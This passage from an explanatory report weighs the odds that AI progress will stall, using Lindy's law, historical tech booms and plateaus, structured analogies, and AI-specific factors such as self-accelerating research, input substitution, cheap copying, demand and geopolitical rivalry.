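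3. The chance that the share is above 7/9 is 1 − 7/9 = 2/9, or 22%.

In general, a trend that is a years old ends within t more years with probability

t / (a + t).

The rule is better known in physics as Gott's rule, after the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott. According to an early critique, *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, Gott thought of it at the Berlin Wall in 1969. The Wall was eight years old, and Gott gave it a 50% chance of lasting another 2⅔ to 24 years. It fell 20 years later, within that range.

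Gott usually states a 95% range for how much longer something will last, from 1/39 of its present age to 39 times that age. For AI scaling, the range is two months to 273 years. The "average" in Lindy's law must mean the median, because the formula gives very long futures so much weight that the mean is infinite.

The physicist Carlton Caves has the most careful objection. The argument in the three steps is sound for someone who knows that a trend is under way but doesn't know its age, as Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, shows. Once the age is known, what matters is how long trends of this kind usually last. If Π(t) is the chance that such a trend lasts at least t years, then

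chance of at least t more years = Π(a + t) / Π(a).

This matches Gott's rule at every age only if Π(t) is proportional to 1/t. In that case, half of all trends that reach a given age go on to reach twice that age, whether it is one year or a hundred. The rule fails badly for human lives, since it would mean that half of all fifty-year-olds live to 100. Caves concludes that the rule suits only phenomena with no identifiable time scale.

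Even a little knowledge can change the estimate a lot. In 1996 the Chicago White Sox had not won baseball's World Series since 1917, and Gott's rule gave them a 10% chance of winning by 2005. Caves points out that treating all the teams as equally good gives 1 − (29/30)⁹, or 26%. They won in 2005. Similarly, processor clock speeds had been rising for 31 years in 2002, so the rule gave a 6% chance that growth would end within two years. Engineers who knew how close chips were to their power limit had reason to put the chance much higher.

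For AI, the result also depends on when the trend began. The table compares Alexander's date with two others and adds an estimate from the AI Impacts counts. Heninger's 23 periods of progress total about 460 years, and 18 plateaus or slowdowns interrupted them, a rate of about 4% a year. The last row assumes that this rate doesn't change with the trend's age.

| Assumption | Chance the trend ends within two years | Within four years |
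|---|---|---|
| Lindy's law, trend began in 2010 (rapid growth in computing power) | 11% | 20% |
| Lindy's law, trend began in 2019 (Alexander's date) | 22% | 36% |
| Lindy's law, trend began in 2024 (reasoning models) | 50% | 67% |
| Constant rate from the AI Impacts counts | 8% | 15% |

Alexander applies the law to the time until a trend "changes shape", which includes speeding up, so none of these figures is the probability that AI will plateau. By that standard, one AI trend has already ended, because METR's time horizons began to double faster.

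Alexander recommends the law only "in conditions of true ignorance", and forecasters aren't truly ignorant about AI. They know roughly how fast companies can build data centres, for instance, and Caves says the rule doesn't apply when that kind of time scale is known. The law is more useful for challenging someone who announces that AI is about to stall. If that person has no model of the cause, a 22% chance of a stall within two years is a more reasonable starting point than near certainty.

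### Booms that end in a bust

*What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI* (Warren and Gildea, 2026) summarises William Gildea's study of nearly 800 technologies over three centuries. Gildea found some 200 investment booms that required a physical buildout, such as factories or power stations, and three in four ended in a bust. In the busts, share prices fell by a median of 58% within three years of their peak. The summary doesn't define a boom or a bust, and the three-in-four figure depends heavily on both definitions.

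The three-in-four figure also applies only to the 200 booms. If each technology had at most one boom, about 150 of nearly 800 technologies, or one in five, went through a boom and a bust of this kind. AI clearly belongs with the technologies that boomed, given what companies are spending on data centres, so three in four is the more relevant figure.

*Two Centuries of Innovations and Stock Market Bubbles* (Sorescu, Sorescu and colleagues, 2018) examined 51 major innovations introduced between 1825 and 2000. It found that 73% of them were accompanied by bubbles, meaning rapid rises and then falls in the share prices of the companies behind them. More radical and more visible innovations had bigger bubbles. The 73% is almost the same as Gildea's figure, but the match may be partly luck, because Gildea counts building booms and this study starts from innovations already known to be important.

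As in an AI winter, the technology may keep improving throughout a bust. Sorescu and colleagues found that the companies' shares still earned more than expected between the start and the end of the bubble, which suggests that the innovations added value despite the bubble. The Nasdaq, an American share index with many technology companies, fell by nearly 77% between March 2000 and September 2002. According to the book *Bubbles and Crashes*, it did not regain its March 2000 value, adjusted for inflation, until January 2018. In those years, processors kept getting faster and neural networks became the leading method in AI.

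A bust can also coincide with a real stall, as it did in one of Gildea's examples, American nuclear power in the 1970s, when reactor orders stalled. Gildea's count therefore includes both technologies that stopped spreading and technologies that only disappointed their shareholders, so three in four is not the share that plateaued.

The distinction already matters for AI. *Dead Load* (Rastogi, 2026) reports that the main index of American chip shares fell by 12.25% on 5 November 2026, to more than a third below its June peak. In the same month, METR's time horizon for the best model reached about a working week.

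Share prices can still affect progress later, because companies use high share prices to raise money. Sorescu and colleagues found that the bigger the bubble, the more new capital companies raised by selling shares. Warren and Gildea see two similarities between AI and past busts: investors can buy shares in companies that do nothing but AI, and outsiders are paying for much of the construction, often with loans. Unlike those busts, AI so far doesn't lack paying customers. Warren and Gildea estimate that revenue from AI infrastructure covers 143% of the yearly cost of the data centres in service. To cover the cost of those that companies have committed to for the next two years, revenue would have to grow by 64% a year, or 2.7-fold in total.

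### Choosing cases because they stalled

Airliners, processors, reactors, antibiotics, fusion and early AI are well-known examples because something about each of them stalled, so they can't show how often stalls happen. A writer looking for examples could find the same six whether 100 or 900 of every 1,000 technologies stalled within fifty years.

AI Impacts has a better sample, but it is not random either. Three of its series come from Sahal's case studies and the other eight from the group's own search for sudden jumps in progress. A jump stands out most after a flat stretch, so that search may have favoured series with plateaus. All 11 series contain at least one plateau or slowdown, and together they spent about 45% of their recorded years in one. Because of how the series were chosen, that figure is not a reliable estimate for technologies in general.

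How often technologies stall is also hard to define, because each technology has many measures, and some stall while others improve. A count of stalls can be high or low depending on which measures people chose to record.

Selecting examples can just as easily make plateaus look rarer than they are, as Alexander's list of failed forecasts does. A fair estimate would need a list of technologies and measures that someone drew up before knowing how any of them turned out.

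### Does forecasting by analogy work?

People who pick a single historical case tend to pick one that suits them. In *Structured analogies for forecasting*, Green and Armstrong (2007) tested whether a stricter procedure helps. They gave experts disguised descriptions of eight real conflicts, including a threatened strike by nurses, a hostile takeover bid and a dispute between two countries over a dam, and asked them to choose each outcome from a list of three to six options.

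Some experts simply made a forecast. Others listed as many similar cases as they could, noted similarities and differences, rated each case's similarity from 0 to 10, and matched its outcome to one on a list of possible outcomes. The researchers then used the outcome of the highest-rated case as the forecast, even if the expert expected something else. *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, a working paper by Green and Armstrong (2004), gives the results in detail.

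| Method | Correct forecasts |
|---|---|
| Chance | 28% |
| Experts without a procedure | 32% |
| Structured analogies, all experts | 46% |
| Experts who thought of one analogy | 38% |
| Experts who thought of two or more | 56% |
| Two or more, with direct experience of the closest | 60% |

Structured analogies did better in seven of the eight conflicts. Experts made 22 forecasts that contradicted the analogies they had just listed. Only 25% of those forecasts were right, whereas applying the fixed rule to the same analogies would have scored 45%. Discussing the problem with colleagues didn't help, and neither did long experience in managing conflicts.

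The experiment doesn't quite show that more analogies make better forecasts, because nobody assigned the experts to think of one case or several, and those who thought of several may have known more. Pooling all the analogies, by counting how many pointed to each outcome, gave only 40% accuracy. The gain seems to come from having several cases to choose from and using the closest, so an average over loosely related cases may be less useful than one good match.

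Green and Armstrong suspect that people without a procedure look for an analogy that supports their forecast and then stop searching. In their example, American regulators approved an oil refinery at Eastport, Maine, based on the safety record of one similar port, Milford Haven in Wales. Milford Haven had not been open long enough to have much of a record, and in 1996 a supertanker ran aground there and spilled 70,000 tonnes of oil.

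In one story, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his team were designing a school course and expected to finish in 18 to 30 months. Kahneman asked a member with experience of such projects how similar teams had done. About 40% had given up, and none of the rest had finished in less than seven years. Kahneman's team took eight years. The member had known how the other teams had done but had not used that knowledge until Kahneman asked.

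Eight conflicts are a small sample, and all of them depended on decisions that a few people had to make soon. Forecasting a technology's course over decades is a different kind of problem, and 46% accuracy still means that most of the forecasts were wrong. Even so, the results count against the usual practice of basing each AI scenario on a single historical analogue, as the OECD paper does.

### The cases compared

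The table sets out the six historical cases in the same terms. Lengths run to late 2026 where a plateau has not ended.

| What stopped | Cause | Length | What kept improving | Restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airliner speed, about 1960 | Steep rise in drag near the speed of sound, then fuel costs and a ban on supersonic flight over land | 66 years, unfinished | Fuel use, fares, safety | None; test flights and a proposed noise rule |
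| Processor clock speed, about 2003 | Voltage could fall no further, so faster chips overheated | 23 years, unfinished | Transistor counts, number of cores, graphics processors | None in clock speed; makers switched to several cores in 2005 |
| American reactor orders, 1974 | Slower growth in electricity demand, then rising costs and stricter rules | About 35 years | Output of existing reactors; construction in Asia | Two new reactors by 2024, and work to reopen three old ones |
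| Discovery of new antibiotic classes, 1960s to 1980s | Screening kept finding the same compounds; later, low profits | About 40 years | New drugs from old classes, until the 1980s | Possible: two new classes approved in 2025 |
| Best tokamak result in fusion (triple product), 1995 | The next machine had to be far larger and took decades to build | 31 years, unfinished | Length of plasma pulses, laser fusion | Lasers beat the record for energy gain in 2021; new tokamaks under construction |
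| AI's funding and reputation, late 1980s | Expert systems cost too much to maintain and did too little | About 20 years | Computing power, statistical methods, speech recognition | Neural networks trained on graphics processors, from 2012 |

The median length of these plateaus is about 33 years, although three are still running, compared with 18 years for those on Heninger's AI Impacts list. Part of the difference probably comes from selection, because people remember a stall of half a century and forget that fibre-optic cables stopped improving for five years in the 1980s. A forecaster who relies on the famous cases is likely to overestimate how long a plateau will last.

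For airliners, reactors and antibiotics, one obstacle started the plateau and others helped prolong it. By the time American utilities needed more capacity, for example, reactors had become very expensive and few people knew how to build them. Removing the original cause may therefore not be enough to restart progress, especially after a long stall.

The strongest recoveries came from graphics processors, neural networks and laser fusion, which had developed outside the main effort. All three were already working on a smaller scale or for another purpose when the older approach stalled, and they took years to overtake it. No similar substitute was ready when progress in airliners and antibiotics stalled.

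## Where the comparison with AI fails

Every past technology differs from AI in some way, but a difference matters more if it separates AI from all of the past cases. Six differences come close to doing so. One is AI's growing role in its own research, which the Centre for Future Generations gave as a reason to distrust historical analogies.

### AI that speeds up AI research

Unlike airliners, AI models can help develop their successors by writing code, running experiments and suggesting improvements. If this process, called recursive self-improvement, sped up research enough, progress could continue even if companies stopped adding researchers and computers.

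AI agents already do a good deal of this research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete research tasks without help. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the results for tasks of two lengths.

| Time a person would need | Completed unaided, March 2026 | Completed unaided, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
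| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Some of the rise may come from staff getting better at choosing which tasks to hand over. Success still depended heavily on the kind of task. OpenAI's researchers criticised the agents' judgement and credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed. But they said Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce important insights for training the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra.

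Progress doesn't necessarily speed up when AI does more of the work. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reports that its typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR tried to measure the speed of progress directly. Its staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration,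 and was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models did not explain it.

Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Most of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the 80% figure.

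By contrast, Google DeepMind's October safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" in the company's own work, although AI had automated some parts of the research. According to *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, October 2026), the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes.

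The following month, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the *Financial Times* that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in the quality of the Gemini 4 models and the speed of their release. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) adds that he did not claim the process ran without people. His statement and the October finding could both be true, because Google released more Gemini 4 models after the first, and AI could speed up a few releases without changing a trend that covers years. The October finding deserves more weight for now because it rests on a measured trend.

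### Whether the speed-up feeds on itself

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimates that if METR's result is right and AI causes 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. That is five months ahead of *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario in which AI takes over AI research. METR's result was the main reason the group moved its forecasts to 2027.

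Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But a one-time speedup and one that keeps producing further speedups look alike at first, and a single year of data can't distinguish them.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, set out the condition for compounding. Let A be the efficiency of AI algorithms, so that doubling A halves the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability. With the number of researchers and computers fixed,

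growth rate of A ∝ A^(E − 1).

The exponent E has two parts:

E = s + r × c.

- s is the percentage change in the yearly improvement to algorithms when existing algorithms are 1% better. A low value means that each discovery makes the next one harder.
- r is the percentage change in that yearly improvement when AI is 1% more capable.
- c is the percentage gain in AI's capability from algorithms that are 1% better.

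The table shows how a tenfold improvement in algorithms would change the pace of further improvement if E stayed constant.

| E | Growth rate after a tenfold improvement |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32% of the original rate |
| 0.8 | 63% |
| 1.0 | 100% |
| 1.2 | 158% |

When E is below 1, progress slows unless companies add people or computers. AI can still make the slowdown much gentler by raising E, for example from 0.5 to 0.8. Progress speeds up by itself only when E is above 1. In older industries, from farming to semiconductors, the equivalent figure was well below 1.

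Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the feedback from AI to AI research would sustain itself if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index made that research 15% more productive. Their rough figure for the period since the launch of coding agents is 9%, though it has been rising.

Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, cites the same model but concludes that the feedback must become five to ten times stronger. Naam argues that research in real companies is harder than benchmarks, that new ideas get harder to find, and that developers may need better AI just to maintain the present pace. The wide gap between the two estimates shows how little anyone knows about the feedback's strength. The 9% depends on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, which could be too high. But Naam wrote in September that there were no signs of acceleration, and METR's November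 result is evidence against that.

Processors, too, helped to create their own successors, since engineers have long used computers to design new chips, but clock speeds still stopped rising. Better design tools did not change how transistors leak current. A slow step in research could limit AI progress in a similar way. If human judgement and waiting for experiments take up 30% of research time, Amdahl's law limits the total speed-up to 3.3 times, even if AI does everything else instantly. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but a year is short compared with the historical stalls.

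Recursive self-improvement makes a stall somewhat less likely, since even a 1.7-fold speed-up can offset a slowdown elsewhere. It would probably do more to shorten a stall that had already begun. When soil screening stopped producing new antibiotics, drug companies had to hire chemists and wait for them to find another method. An AI company in a stall could within days put thousands of copies of its best model to work on ending it. This would help least if the company had run out of money or chips, because the copies need chips to run.

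### Inputs that can replace one another

A shortage of one input need not stop AI, because developers can partly make up for it with another. Analysts combine two of the inputs in a measure called effective compute:

effective compute = computing power × efficiency of the algorithms.

Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, uses Epoch AI's estimates that the computing power used to train leading models grew 4-fold a year, while better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given result to about a third each year. If a developer used 100 units this year, it would use 400 next year, and each of those would do the work of 3 of this year's units. The new model would therefore have 1,200 units of effective compute, a 12-fold increase. Better algorithms account for about 40% of this growth on a logarithmic scale.

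Cunningham and colleagues give a similar figure for algorithms. The training needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, fell 700-fold by 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

If spending stopped growing, effective compute would still grow, but more slowly. The table is based on the illustrative assumption that a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computing power each year.

| Situation | Computing power, growth per year | Algorithms, growth per year | Effective compute, growth per year | Time to grow 12-fold |
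|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent trend | 4× | 3× | 12× | 12 months |
| Spending stops growing | 1.4× | 3× | 4.2× | 21 months |
| Spending stops growing, and algorithms improve half as fast each year | 1.4× | 1.5× | 2.1× | 40 months |
| Computing power stops growing, and algorithms improve half as fast each year | 1× | 1.5× | 1.5× | 6 years |

The second row is probably too hopeful. Researchers need computing power to test new algorithms, and Cunningham and colleagues point out that algorithms have historically improved while computing power was growing. Algorithms and computing power can therefore only partly replace each other. But even the last row describes a severe slowdown rather than a plateau.

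Effective compute is still only an input, and Ord argues that AI has needed exponentially more of it to make steady gains. Each step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 to GPT-4 used about 70 times as much computing power as the one before. In the scaling laws that OpenAI published in 2020, a model's loss, which measures its errors in predicting text, followed

loss ∝ (computing power)^(−0.05).

Halving the loss therefore takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much computing power. With 12-fold growth in effective compute, loss would fall by about 12% a year. With the 2.1-fold growth in the third row of the table, it would fall by less than 4%. Ord adds that better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for every step but do not change this relationship, so the next step still needs far more than the last.

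Ord doesn't conclude that scaling is a mistake. A small fall in loss can make a model much more useful, and a system that could do half of the world's work would justify enormous costs. People learn without reading the whole internet, which shows that far more efficient methods are possible. Anyone who found one could immediately use it in the data centres that companies built for the old method.

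How long the inputs can keep growing depends heavily on spending. *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that the four companies spent about $410 billion on capital projects in 2025. Their later plans allow for up to $740 billion in 2026, 1.8 times as much. Four more years of growth at that rate would take them to about $7.8 trillion in 2030, more than the yearly output of any country except the United States and China. Spending can't grow this fast for long unless AI soon makes up a large part of the world economy. The world's AI computing capacity has grown even faster, doubling every seven months, or growing 3.3-fold a year, according to an Epoch AI analysis listed in 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026).

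Developers have already replaced one source of progress with another. After the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. Epoch AI warns in *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* that performance may not have improved as much on tasks whose answers are hard to check. Gains from reasoning training should also slow once it takes up much of the computing budget, as *METR Time Horizons* predicted.

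Ray Kurzweil generalises this kind of replacement into a law. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes his view that each technology follows an S-curve and levels off, but the next one builds on it and climbs more steeply. Graphics processors fit this pattern, but antibiotics don't, because the methods that drug companies tried after soil screening worked less well. The pattern describes successful replacements well, but it doesn't guarantee that the next one will arrive in time.

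AI progress depends on several inputs, so a complete stall is less likely, and a shortage of any one input should cause a slowdown first. This offers much less protection against a financial crash, because developers buy chips, experiments, specialist data and researchers' time with the same money. A crash would reduce them all together.

### No known barrier near human ability

Drag rises steeply near the speed of sound, so every airliner manufacturer stopped at about the same speed. Nobody knows of a physical law that would similarly stop AI near human ability. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so matter can produce human intelligence with little power. Physics limits computers too, for example through the speed of light, but there is no reason to expect those limits to coincide with what people can do.

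AI has already passed the best people in some fields without slowing down there. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, recalls that in 2022 a group of forecasters with excellent records gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI won one in July 2025. In November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Williams doubts that superintelligence will arrive very soon, but argues that the best sceptical arguments concern the speed and scale of progress rather than its direction.

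A barrier that isn't physical could still lie near human ability. Models first learn by predicting what people have written, and people then judge many of their answers. If nobody can tell that an answer is better than the best human one, training has no reliable way to reward it. So where no program can check the answers, AI might level off at about the standard its judges can recognise. The weaker results on open-ended work are consistent with this, though they could also be a temporary lag.

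A more general reply is that most past stalls happened without a physical barrier. Engineers could build supersonic airliners, reactors and expert systems, but too few customers would pay what they cost. Of the six cases, only clock speed ran into a limit that manufacturers could not overcome in an ordinary computer by spending more. There may also be barriers that nobody has found yet. Fusion researchers, for example, discovered that their plasmas lost heat faster than the planners of 1976 had allowed for.

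The lack of a barrier therefore changes the probable kind of stall more than the likelihood of one. AI companies are less likely to all get stuck at the same level of ability, however much they spend, and more likely to stop because the next improvement isn't worth the price. Cheaper computing or richer customers could in principle end such a stall, but economic stalls can last for decades, as in the United States, which went 35 years without new orders for nuclear reactors.

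### Models that cost little to copy

Manufacturers have to build every airliner and reactor separately, but a developer that has trained a model can copy it to another data centre for almost nothing. Use of the model can therefore spread quickly even if nobody trains a better one.

The number of copies at work can also grow within a single organisation. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI's agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher each day in October, an elevenfold increase. At the peak of an average day, more than two thirds of the researchers had at least four agents running at once. These figures measure activity, not useful results, but they show how fast use can grow in an organisation that already has the models.

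A group of copies may also achieve more than one copy can. *After AGI*, sensemaker's commentary on a Google DeepMind report, argues that the important question about human-level AI is what happens when people can copy digital minds, speed them up, coordinate them and let them share experience. Companies could keep working on these capabilities during a performance stall. A thousand copies that divide the work and check one another's results might finish a project that a single copy can't, although this works best when the project splits into separate parts.

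Running the copies still costs money. OpenAI values the median researcher's use of agents at $2,400 a day at list prices, and *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports up to $23,000 a day for the heaviest users. Chips also limit the number of copies. If a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computing power each year as it did the year before, a fixed budget could run 5.4 times as many copies after five years. Companies that gave up on training larger models could also use their training chips to run existing ones.

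Other technologies besides AI are cheap to copy. A pill is cheap to make once chemists know the recipe, and companies could already copy ordinary software in the 1990s. Many companies still needed years to reorganise their work around that software, and hospitals are slow to adopt medical AI no matter how many copies exist.

Copying could make a performance stall more likely. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (2026) that fierce competition from openly available models holds down prices. If customers can get a slightly older model for little more than the cost of running it, the developer of the newest model has less time to recover what it spent. Drug companies, by contrast, have patents that keep competitors from selling the same compound for some years.

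Cheap copying makes an AI stall different in kind from earlier plateaus, but no less likely. After airliner speeds levelled off, airlines took decades to bring flying to billions of passengers because they had to buy the aircraft. With AI, the largest changes to work and daily life could come during a stall, especially if people stopped waiting for the next model and learned to use the one they had.

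### Demand for more capable AI

Few airline passengers would pay much extra to save a few hours, whereas a more capable AI model can do old tasks better and take on tasks that earlier models could not do. Ord suggests that AI's financial returns might therefore grow much faster than technical measures of its quality.

Revenue so far supports the argument. Todd calculates that the revenue of the leading AI companies, not counting Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at 8-fold a year in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic's about 10-fold, so total growth sped up as Anthropic's share increased. Todd leaves open whether Anthropic can keep growing at that rate once it makes up most of the total.

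OpenAI's staff also value access to the best models highly. In a survey of 101 of them, the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. They are unusual customers because they work on AI and don't pay the bill themselves, but they are also among the heaviest users in the world, and their demand shows no sign of being met.

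A sceptic can answer that growth in revenue shows demand for AI, but not necessarily for better AI. Much of the growth comes from new customers and wider use of existing models. For many everyday requests, the newest model does little better than a cheaper one. If that becomes true of most customers' requests, developers will compete on price, as airlines did after 1960. A long trend in demand can also end suddenly, as American utilities found after 1973.

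Total revenue is therefore a poor guide to how much more capability buyers will want. Forecasters should look at how much more customers will pay for the most capable model than for one released a year earlier. The National Research Council estimated demand for supersonic travel in a similar way. If the premium for the newest AI model stays high while older ones get cheaper, buyers still want more capability. If the premium shrinks towards zero, developers will struggle to fund the next model, even in a year of record revenue.

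For now, strong demand makes an economic stall less likely, because companies can use the income from one model to pay for the next. Demand would also help shorten a stall that began with a financial crash, because customers would still be there when investors returned, which was not true of expert systems. But demand does little to prevent a stall with a technical cause, just as millions of patients' need for new antibiotics has not made the drugs easier to find.

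### Rivalry between states and companies

Competition gives each developer a reason to continue even if all of them would prefer to slow down. Fisher and Severini trace this argument to the computer scientist and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who wrote in 1993 that superintelligent machines would bring such an advantage that people would stop at nothing to build them first. Fisher and Severini add that belief in this advantage is enough to create the pressure, so two governments that both expect AI to decide their future will race whether or not they are right.

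In September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, publicly called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for governments to introduce mandatory safety rules, according to *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026). OpenAI had just described how it was using AI to speed up its research. A company that slows down alone may lose its lead, so even people in charge of the research may need rules that bind their competitors.

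Countries also competed over earlier technologies, but rivalry was much better at starting programmes than at sustaining them once the likely gains looked small. Congress stopped funding an American supersonic airliner even though both foreign rivals were already flying, and the United States lost little by dropping out. Funding for AI also fell once the systems disappointed, despite fear of Japan's Fifth Generation project.

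Governments kept paying for fast aircraft when they saw a military use for them, as with the SR-71 spy plane. AI is useful to armies and intelligence services as well as to businesses. If AI speeds up its own improvement, a country that fell behind might find it very hard to catch up. Rivalry between countries could therefore support AI for longer than it supported supersonic airliners.

This makes a deliberate halt less likely, especially one that needs several countries to agree. It has much less effect on a stall caused by failed methods, because competing laboratories can all run out of good ideas. It might cause a stall if a conflict cut off the supply of advanced chips, as in the British government's "Open Frontier" scenario. If commercial development became unprofitable, governments might continue it in secret. Public models would then level off while the governments' systems kept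 improving, and someone who followed only the published results would wrongly conclude that progress had stopped.
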